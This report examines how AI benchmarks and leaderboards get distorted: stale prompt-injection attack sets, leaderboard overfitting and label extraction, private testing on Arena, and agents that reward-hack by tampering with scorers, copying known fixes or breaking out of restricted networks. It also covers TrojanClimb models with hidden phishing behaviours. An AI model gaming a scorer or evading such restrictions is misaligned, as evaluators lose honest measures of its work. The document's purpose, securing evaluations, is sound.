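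The benchmark from the 2025 competition quickly became outdated. It contained 4,700 selected attacks, and most models of the time broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. In 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting results on it because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The company switched to a set of 1,130 attacks in 28 new scenarios from the newer competitions.

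Models can also rank differently on attacks saved from a competition than in the competition itself. Dziemian and colleagues saved 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the live contest by a wide margin, but it failed on 45% of the saved attacks, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. Success rates depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken. The 44 saved attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had broken Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A set built mostly from attacks on weak models will therefore make the strongest models look almost invulnerable.

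Anthropic similarly warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on its new set is not directly comparable with the others, because the model was included in the competition that supplied the attacks. After the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Gray Swan gave the participating companies the attacks on their own models and on models with public weights. Companies that trained on this material may have an advantage on later sets with similar attacks.

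Safeguards outside the model further complicate the comparison. Anthropic tested its own models without them but tested its rivals' models through public services that may have included them. In a separate test of browser agents, adding safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports prompt-injection results that include its fallback system, in which Claude Opus 4.8 can take over when a classifier blocks a request. These results are closer to what users get, but they can reflect both models.

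### Comparing one competition with the next

Live competitions avoid stale attacks, but their results are hard to compare over time. In the 2025 competition 3.4% of attempts succeeded, and in the first of the later ones 3.2% did. These similar rates don't show how much agents improved, because the later contest had about a quarter as many participants and a smaller prize fund, allowed only indirect attacks, and required most successes to be concealed. It also used new models and scenarios.

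The pool of attackers keeps changing even when the rules stay the same. Forbes put the Arena's community at about 15,000 people, and Gray Swan put it at more than 23,000 in December 2026. Newcomers may lower the success rate, while regulars learn from earlier rounds and raise it.

An organiser could measure part of this effect by keeping a few old models in every round. If attackers broke an unchanged model in 5% of attempts in one round and 8% in the next, the attackers had improved or the scenarios had become easier to attack. A new model that stayed at 5% would then look better than its raw figures suggest. Models with public weights work best for this, because the organiser can be sure they have not changed.

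### Were more capable models more robust?

In the 2024 AgentDojo results, more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because they were better at carrying out the attacker's goal. In the 2025 competition, there was little consistent relationship between a model's capability and how easily it was hijacked.

Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation across their 13 models was −0.31, so more capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was not statistically significant. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data can't rule out a strong negative correlation or a modest positive one.

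A model's maker seemed to matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within one company's range, the more capable models usually did better. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's newer tests of OpenAI's models show the same pattern. In those tests, 15 attempts broke GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, 20.0% of the time and the other two versions 30.4% and 43.9% of the time.

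Two models from the same company can rank differently on different tests. On the newer competition set, attacks given 15 attempts succeeded 2.6% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 but only 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Letting a model reason before it acts also has mixed effects. For Claude Opus 4.8, it reduced attack success from 17.44% to 7.03% in the coding test but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test.

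## Keeping hidden tests informative

AdvGLUE and GSM1k hid their test items. Hiding items stops participants from training on them, but participants can still learn about the items from their scores. If someone submits two versions of a model and they score 81.0% and 81.6% on 1,000 hidden items, that person knows the second version got six more right and will probably keep whatever changed. After many rounds of this, the model can fit those 1,000 items better than new ones.

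### Why the top score is usually too high

The winning score on a busy leaderboard tends to be inflated even if nobody adapts a model to the test. Suppose 100 models make independent errors and each has a true accuracy of 80%, the share it would get right on an endless supply of similar items. On *n* hidden items, each score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), and the best of the 100 scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above 80%.

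| Hidden items | Standard deviation of one score | Typical best score of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | About 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | About 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | About 81% |

The winner on 1,000 items therefore scores about 3 points too high, and the winner on 100 items about 10, although neither is better than the other 99 models. If the platform tests only the winner on new items, the winner's expected score is 80%. If it tests all 100 models on the new items and announces the new leader, the leader's score will be too high by the same amount as before. New items remove the effect of adapting to the old ones, but the highest of many scores is still partly due to luck.

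Real models often share training data and designs, so they tend to fail on the same items, and chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. This makes the winner's advantage smaller than in the table.

### Working out hidden labels from scores

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that extracts the answers on purpose. It works on any test with yes-or-no labels:

1. Submit many files of random labels.
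2. Keep the files that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, take the majority label among the kept files, and submit the result.

Each kept file agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random files, the final submission should score about 57% on the hidden labels but 50% on any other items. This inflation of the score is proportional to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of labels.

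Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a test with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final submission was no better than guessing on the other 8,000, but its public score was strongly inflated.

Requiring participants to upload a model would not prevent this, because a program can calculate a random-looking label from each picture's pixels. The attack fails when the answer is a long text or a software fix, since random guesses would almost never be right. On such tests, information still leaks, but more slowly, when participants keep the changes that raise their scores.

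### What the usual defences cost

Limiting the number of submissions is the simplest defence. The inflation from the attack grows with √*k*, where *k* is the number of submissions, so cutting submissions from 400 to 100 halves the inflation. But honest participants lose chances to correct mistakes, and uploads that don't run use up some of their attempts. Participants can also evade the limit by opening more accounts.

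Platforms can also publish coarser scores. When Blum and Hardt wrote, the competition site Kaggle typically rounded scores to the nearest 0.00001. On a test of 4,000 yes-or-no items, one answer changes the score by 0.00025, so that rounding would not hide even a single changed answer. Blum and Hardt's proof that the attack works covers any rounding finer than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of items. For 4,000 items, that is 1.6 percentage points. Coarser rounding would leave many models tied.

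Kaggle mainly protects its hidden tests by dividing them in two. Participants see scores on the public portion during the competition, and the private portion decides the final ranking. In one contest on photo quality, Kaggle used 3,600 items for the public portion and 8,400 for the private one. The split protects the final ranking but does not make the public scores more accurate, and it leaves fewer items in each portion.

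Participants also have to choose which submissions will count before they know the private scores. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) describes a Kaggle contest with 4,355 teams and about 500 hidden problems. Patel's best public score was 0.85, and a submission Patel had not selected for final scoring got 0.86 on the private portion. That difference is within chance variation, since at 85% accuracy a score on 500 problems has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and a score on a smaller portion has a larger one. Public scores could not have reliably identified the submission that would do best on the private portion.

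An entirely new final test gives the strongest protection, but someone has to write and check the items, and they start to leak after one use.

Overfitting to the public score may be less of a danger in ordinary competitions than the attack suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest this may be because participants learn very little from the public score when they use it only to check whether a new version clearly beats their previous best.

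### The Ladder rule

Blum and Hardt turned that habit into a rule for the leaderboard, which they call the Ladder. It works with error rates, so lower is better, and the organiser first chooses a step size η. Then, for each submission:

1. The platform calculates the submission's error rate on the hidden items.
2. If this is lower than the participant's published best by more than η, the platform rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best.
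3. Otherwise, the platform publishes the old best again.

The first submission always gets a score, because there is no earlier best to beat. With a step of one percentage point, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Actual error on the hidden items | Needed for a new score | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | – | 20% |
| 2 | 19.4% | Below 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.7% | Below 19% | 19% |
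| 4 | 18.2% | Below 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 24.0% | Below 18% | 19% |

The participant cannot tell that submission 4 was slightly better than submission 3 or that submission 5 was much worse. This defeats the random-label attack, which depends on knowing which submissions did slightly better than chance. It also prevents honest participants from learning whether a small change helped.

The guarantee concerns the published best, not the score of every submission. Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as

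max over *t* of | min over *i* ≤ *t* of *R*(*fᵢ*) − *Rₜ* |

where *R*(*fᵢ*) is the true error rate of submission *i* and *Rₜ* is the figure published after submission *t*. With a suitable step size, this error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

The Ladder's bound depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 barely changes it. The same increase multiplies the √(*k*/*n*) inflation of ordinary scoring by ten.

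The proof relies on the fact that the published figure can change only a limited number of times. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the figure can fall by η only about 1/η times. A participant learns only when each fall happened and what the new figure was. So little feedback allows relatively few sequences of submissions, and a large enough hidden set gives accurate error rates for the submissions in all of these sequences at once.

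For tests of ordinary size, the guarantee is weak. With 4,000 hidden items and 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's full inequality ensures only that the published figure is within about 20 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, even with the best choice of η. They also proved that no rule can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log *k* / *n*), which is below their own bound and so leaves room for improvement. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) used a randomised version of their rule to improve the bound's dependence on the number of items from *n*^(−1/3) to *n*^(−0.4). Halving the bound then takes a little under six times as many items, instead of eight.

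In practice, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size, *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new submission's errors and the previous best's. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of 4,000 items, the new one has to get about 14 more items right. Blum and Hardt also adapted an attack to the Ladder, and the published score stayed within the range expected from chance.

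They also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from the photo contest. Among the top ten, sixth and eighth place swapped on the private ranking, and fifth to seventh place changed order on the public one. Most of the top ten were too close to separate anyway, since only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the leader after correction for multiple comparisons. Because little overfitting had occurred in that contest, these results show that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack.

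The simplest way to use the Ladder is to run it separately for each participant, but a participant can undermine this by opening extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, so someone with ten accounts would require a test about ten times as large. Blum and Hardt offer a more conservative alternative that compares each submission with the current holder of every rank, whoever submitted it.

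The Ladder is also awkward for publishing a robustness gap. If a platform ran one Ladder for standard scores and another for scores on modified tasks, the two best scores it published might come from different versions of a model. Prediction files create the same problem.

### Eleven public scenarios and eleven hidden ones

The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge shows that a public score can reveal little when the test is very small. Participants improved software agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. In the planning track, they changed how an agent planned its work, and in the execution track, they changed how it carried out a fixed plan. All the agents used the same language model. The organisers scored submissions on 11 public scenarios during development, then ran each team's best public submission on 11 hidden scenarios about new kinds of equipment.

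Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, report these results:

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Average change | −11.30 | −1.40 |
| Rank correlation between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |

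In planning, teams scored lower on the hidden tests than on the public ones, but much of the ranking stayed the same. In execution, the average score hardly changed, but the public ranking did not predict the hidden one. The public leader fell from 72.73 to 45.45, while two teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64.

These scores are imprecise because each is based on only 11 scenarios. A score of 72.73 means eight solved and 45.45 means five, so the leader solved three fewer on the hidden test. An agent that solves each scenario half the time has an 11% chance of solving at least eight in one attempt. If its results vary independently from run to run, it has a 70% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts, and the rules allowed each team 50. Choosing each team's best public submission for the hidden test therefore made a lower hidden score likely, even without deliberate tuning. The hidden scenarios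 may also have been harder. With only 13 teams, the data are compatible with a moderate positive correlation in execution, so Patel and colleagues go too far in concluding that the public scores carry no signal.

The final ranking gave the public score 60% of the weight in each track and the hidden score only 30%. The team that fell from 72.73 to 45.45 in execution still won overall. The remaining 10% was for similarity in meaning, but the organisers left that score on a scale of 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it added almost nothing. Correcting the scale would have put the second-placed team first.

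The challenge also shows the weaknesses of submission limits. Of 300 recorded attempts, 53 failed the platform's format checks but still counted towards the 50 attempts each team was allowed. More than half of the 149 registered teams listed several accounts on the host site, and the organisers had to match accounts to teams by hand.

### ARC Prize's hundred private tasks

The ARC-AGI puzzles that preceded ARC Prize's interactive games show a few examples of coloured grids changing according to an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) confirm in *ARC-AGI-2* that four large competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and they estimate that participants received about 10,000 scores on them.

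The ARC Prize team treats this as a serious risk of overfitting but does not measure how much occurred. The random-label attack would not work here, because an answer can be a grid of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Participants could still learn which methods gained points. In 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the teams together solved 49%, mostly by having a program try a huge number of possible rules. A later team could have gained a lot by finding out which of these methods to combine.

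Comparing public and private scores was inconclusive because the public evaluation tasks were generally easier. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found drops of 10–20% from public to private scores, but only 13 of the 66 papers it covered reported both.

ARC-AGI-2, which the team released in 2025, has separate sets of 120 semi-private tasks for scores during the competition and 120 private tasks for the final result (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The 2025 competition received 15,154 entries, so the semi-private set may have produced more scores in one season than the old private set had in four competitions. But none of those scores came from the tasks that decided the prizes. The team also matched the sets so that people's average accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between them, which makes a large difference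 between a model's scores on different sets much easier to interpret.

This matching was expensive. The 407 participants took part in 515 test sessions and earned $115–150 per session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Those payments alone come to roughly $100,000.

Commercial models face other rules, because ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the companies' servers. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, companies must agree not to retain the data and should not expect repeated tests to guide development. The foundation publishes the score from a single run instead of an average, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. Before it accepts an outside submission, it also checks that the public and semi-private scores differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit is a useful check because the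 two ARC-AGI-2 sets are closely matched, but a 15-point limit could miss a good deal of overfitting.

The foundation also tracks this gap over time, since a shrinking gap could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. However, the gap also has to shrink as models approach 100% on both sets, so it becomes a less useful sign of leakage as models improve.

Unfamiliar tasks can show when a system has been tuned to familiar ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game known in advance and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

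### Testing many versions and publishing one

A company can also benefit from luck by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best result. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, which has no connection with Gray Swan's Arena. Visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site converts the votes into ratings. The site has no hidden test set, but choosing the best of several ratings inflates the result just as it does with test scores.

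*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private model versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested between January and March 2025. It found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit of private testing, but their paper gives inconsistent results. A summary gives a gain of about 100 rating points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. They also ran two small experiments on the site itself. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

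In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also points out that the two identical copies had overlapping error margins.

The operators have the better argument about the size of the effect, though 11 points may be too low for models with fewer votes. The two identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points from luck. That is much less than 100, but more than the 17 points that separated the two copies, with four models ranked between them.

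Part of a larger gain could also be genuine, because versions of a model differ and private testing helps a company find the one voters prefer. The operators consider this a benefit to users. But the rating is misleading if people cannot get the version that earned it, as happened with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model was customised for human preference. The site then added the publicly released version.

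Private tests also give companies data. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one version to three, the share of the site's prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Training a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test of similar questions. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gain, but companies still benefit from seeing more of the questions that voters ask.

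Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time. The operators adopted neither proposal. In 2025, they promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release.

The rules that Arena published on 30 April 2026 go somewhat further. Any model tested anonymously now gets a preliminary score until it has enough new votes after its release, however many versions the company tried. A company that makes a model available on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions will be identical, and Arena removes the model's score if they differ. Companies may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before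 its test is complete.

The new votes deal with luck fairly well, because they come after the company has chosen which version to release. A platform with hidden test items could do the same by testing the released model on items that were not used to test any of the private versions. Arena's rules do not require companies to disclose how many versions they tested, so readers still cannot tell how much private testing went into a rating.

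## Securing the scorer and the host

A participant who can influence the scorer doesn't need to know the hidden answers. If Finch's container could write to the harness's results file, Finch's makers could report 1,000 correct labels without classifying any photographs. If they did the same for the altered photographs, the leaderboard would show Finch with perfect accuracy and a robustness gap of zero.

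Agents make this a practical problem because they can write programs, search the disk and use the internet, and some take shortcuts without being asked. Researchers call raising a score without doing the intended task reward hacking. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, distinguish two forms. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without achieving the task's purpose.

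### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes:

| Flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No isolation | The submission and the scorer share a machine or process, so the submission can alter the scoring |
| Answers within reach | The submission can read the reference answers on its own machine or at a public address |
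| Running submitted text | The scorer executes part of an answer as code |
| Unprotected judge | A language model does the scoring, and an answer can contain instructions to it |
| Loose matching | The scorer accepts a long answer if the right word appears anywhere in it |
| Gaps in the logic | The scorer sometimes gives credit without checking the answer, for instance after an error |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer accepts results or logs that the submission could have written |
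| Excessive permissions | The submission has powers the task doesn't require, such as administrator rights |

The unprotected judge is open to prompt injection, which is why AgentDojo's scorer is ordinary code.

SWE-bench runs an agent's fix and the hidden tests in the same container, and the scorer accepts the test results that come out of it. The submitted code can influence those results, so a submission could make failed tests look like passes. Separately, OpenAI found faulty tests that reject correct fixes.

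The harness restores the original test files before scoring. CAISI found several models editing those files, but the restoration made every attempt useless. Other files remain unprotected, and the submission still controls much of the container.

The eight classes overlap. Wang and colleagues list the SWE-bench flaw under isolation in one place, under trust in another, and under trust and faulty logic in a third, so their counts for each class are only approximate.

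### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

The same group built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code in their study) to attack a benchmark. BenchJack first maps how the harness works and where data from a submission reaches the scorer. It then looks for each of the eight flaws, with help from ordinary code-scanning tools. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it, and improves it until the score stops rising.

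For the result to be meaningful, the exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and leave the benchmark's files unchanged before the run. It may use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

BenchJack found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks. On nine of them, the exploit achieved a near-perfect score without solving a single task. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, so the total number of flaws says little about how exploitable a benchmark is. A second coding agent then repaired each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked it again:

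| Benchmark | What agents do | Exploitable tasks at first | After the first repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | A mixture of tasks | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) |
| FrontierSWE | Very long coding projects | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning contests | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) |
| NetArena | Manage computer networks | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) |
| OSWorld | Use desktop software | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) |
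| SkillsBench | Coding with supplied skills | 79 of 88 | 79 (90%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix software | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix software | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a command line | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) |
| WebArena | Use websites | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) |

The paper isn't always consistent about these totals. For example, its overview gives Terminal-Bench 89 tasks instead of 241.

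These figures measure how easily an attacker could fool each scorer, not how much cheating has inflated published scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether models use these exploits in normal runs, and that models might find some of them hard to devise. As with AutoAttack, failing to find an attack doesn't prove that the target is secure.

### Which repairs held

The first repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena. Three rounds of audit and repair brought all four below 10%, and OSWorld and WebArena to zero. The paper describes this as a fall from near 100%, which is true of three of them, but AgentBench started at 33%.

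The best predictor of whether a repair worked was the source of the data that the scorer read. Repairs mostly worked when that data came from a different container, process or user account from the submission's. When the submission and the scorer shared a container, the submission could tamper with whatever the repair relied on, so repairs mostly failed.

SWE-bench Pro's repaired harness blocks network access, makes the working files read-only and interprets the test logs on the host, outside the container. No exploit worked on the 465 non-Python tasks, but 171 of the 266 Python tasks remained exploitable because the submission could still influence what went into the logs.

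Terminal-Bench's repairs relied on a secret marker around the test output to show that it had come through the expected channel, but the submission could still take control of the program that wrote the output. On SWE-bench Verified, the repaired harness rejected submissions that contained certain file types, but BenchJack used a type it did not block. More repairs of this kind would probably lead to more workarounds. Benchmarks like these need a redesign that puts the scorer where submissions can't reach it.

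SkillsBench shows on a small scale what such a redesign can do. The exploit worked on 79 tasks both before and after technical faults were repaired. Before the repairs, those faults stopped it on the other nine tasks. Afterward, changes to individual tasks stopped it, including one that ran the agent's code in a separate process, away from the expected results.

### Building a safer harness

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. An operator could work through the main points in this order:

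1. Run the scorer outside the submission's container. Copy the answers out before inspecting them, and make the test files and scoring scripts read-only. A coding test has to run the submitted code, so the scorer should run that code in a separate process and check its behaviour from outside.
2. Keep the answers out of reach. Remove them from the submission's machine and check whether anyone could reconstruct them. MLE-bench's repaired harness no longer gave agents access to the folder of private answers, but an agent could still recover nearly all of them from public data.
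3. Treat everything the submission produces as untrusted. Accept only a fixed format and never run an answer as code. Require evidence that every expected test ran and that none failed. If a task crashes, count it as a failure instead of leaving it out of the total.
4. Give the submission only the permissions it needs. In AgentBench, unnecessary permissions would have let an agent that controlled the scorer take over the whole host machine.
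5. Test the harness with an agent that does nothing. If an empty response earns any credit, the task's scoring is faulty.

Simple variants of the last test are also worth running. OSWorld includes about 30 impossible tasks, for which the correct response is to say that they can't be done. An agent that declares every task impossible gets credit for all of these without investigating any. An agent that gives the same long answer to every question would reveal whether the scorer matches answers too loosely.

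An idle agent can't reveal poor isolation, because it never tries to interfere with the scorer. The checklist therefore also includes a deliberate attack on the whole process, from task setup to scoring. An operator should repeat the attack after every change to the harness. However, an automated audit of a large benchmark can be expensive, and its quality depends on the coding agent that carries it out.

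The checklist's advice on answers also applies to feedback during a run. MLE-bench originally gave agents a checking service whose replies could help them infer the answers, much as repeated leaderboard scores can. The repaired service reports only whether a file has the right format.

### Cutting off outside answers

Many coding benchmarks use old problems from public projects, so the correct fixes are already online. An agent with internet access can look them up, even if its training data did not include them. Wang and colleagues cite the model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose makers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project history stored with the task.

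*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports the most detailed measurements. Jain wrote it for Cursor, which sells a coding assistant and its own model, Composer. An automated reviewer read 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the web.

Jain then removed the project history and blocked all internet access except to approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The same restrictions had smaller effects on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

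| Model, at the highest setting listed | Normal access | Restricted access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 points |

Opus 4.8's apparent lead over Opus 4.6 falls from 14.8 points with normal access to 6.0 points with restricted access. Composer 2.5 drops from third place in this table to last.

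The 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro amounts to about 55% of all tasks, but restricting access lowered its score by only 14 points. The model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

Cursor has a commercial interest in how its rivals' models look, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the results more credible. Jain also notes that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, as agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. The tests used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later project history.

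Jain concludes that newer models cheat more, though the pattern was weaker for OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, by contrast, showed no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. The institute thought that training methods mattered a great deal.

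Other studies also suggest that the effect depends on the model and the task. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of code for video games, four of five agent setups retrieved the original source code when they had internet access, and all four scored higher with it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) also left internet access on, but its manual check found no agent looking up a fix, and web use made up less than 1% of the agents' actions.

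Agents can also find answers that other agents have left behind. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write software documentation, describes an audit of its earlier version. In 31% of runs, the agent retrieved the original code change, although the researchers had disguised the project's identity. In another 6%, it copied from earlier agents' work on a shared machine. The current version blocks internet access except to the model providers and starts every run in a fresh container.

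Evaluators differ in how they restrict access to the internet and to project history. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes tests with no network access and no project history from after the original problem report. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, hides the history and blocks GitHub's addresses. CAIS warns that more powerful models may get around these measures and that the official copies of the tasks may still lack them. Allowing only approved addresses is safer than blocking particular sites, since one of the agents Jain studied found the hidden tests and the correct fix on a mirror site.

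Even a restricted network can fail to contain a model. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems to get a benchmark's answers.

Looking up answers distorts the robustness gap just as contamination does. For instance, RealSWE's original and rewritten requests share a published fix, so an agent could copy it both times and look more robust than it is.

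### Reviewing what agents did

Operators can also look for cheating by reading transcripts, the records of what agents did during a run. Hamin and Edelman report that successful cheating was fairly rare in CAISI's older logs. The rate was 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% to 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the type of cheating. It was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software vulnerabilities. These rates are lower bounds and come from models that are now old. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

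CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having language models flag suspicious runs and people check the flagged ones. CAISI got better results when it gave the reviewing models the intended solution and examples of both allowed and forbidden behaviour. It also used several reviewing models because their disagreements exposed unclear rules. The agents need clear rules too, and CAISI had not told them in its instructions that looking up Cybench solutions online was forbidden.

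*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, applies this kind of review to a leaderboard. Language models read every run, and people check each suspected exploit against the agent's commands, the instructions and the scorer. *OWE-Bench* then publishes a list of the deliberate attempts, with each run's score. It counts an attempt even if the agent later reversed it or the harness blocked it. It doesn't require the agent to state its intention, because models differ widely in how much of their reasoning they reveal.

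Publishing transcripts lets outsiders do similar checks. SWE-bench's public logs let people measure the effect of the project-history loophole after it was discovered. CAISI had left internet access on when running SWE-bench Verified, and learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run it without access. The benchmark's documentation was unclear about which setup was preferred.

Review works best as a supplement to a secure harness. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that automated detectors miss reward hacking. Review can also find cheating only after it has happened. A platform that disqualifies runs for cheating has to review the standard and modified tests equally strictly, or the review will change the gap between their scores.

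### Harmful models with good ranks

A submission can follow every rule of the test and still harm the people who download it. Suri and colleagues, who also surveyed the 24 leaderboards, studied this risk in a project called TrojanClimb. They gave models hidden harmful behaviours and calculated where each would have ranked, without submitting any of them:

| Type of model | Hidden behaviour | How often it worked | Rank before | Rank after |
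|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | Favours negative documents about a chosen brand | 97.7% | 57 | 26 |
| Text embedding | Favours documents containing a chosen web address | 93.5% | 57 | 34 |
| Text generation | Adds a phishing link to summaries of product reviews | 89.9% | 59 | 27 |
| Text generation | Puts American themes into children's poems | 83.0% | 59 | 39 |
| Speech | Sounds sleepy when a text mentions a chosen brand | 98.7% | 15 | 20 |
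| Images | Adds a brand's logo to pictures of boys | 96.9% | 6 | 4 |

The embedding and text-generation models rose partly because the researchers had also trained them on the public test data. Hidden test items would have prevented that. But the researchers did not train the speech and image models on test data, yet these still ranked close to where they had started. The image result is less certain, because the researchers had to build their own leaderboard and the model's rank fell somewhat on a second measure of quality.

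Standard test items are unlikely to reveal a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances, and so are adversarial items unless they happen to trigger it. A model with a high standard score and a small robustness gap could therefore still insert phishing links.

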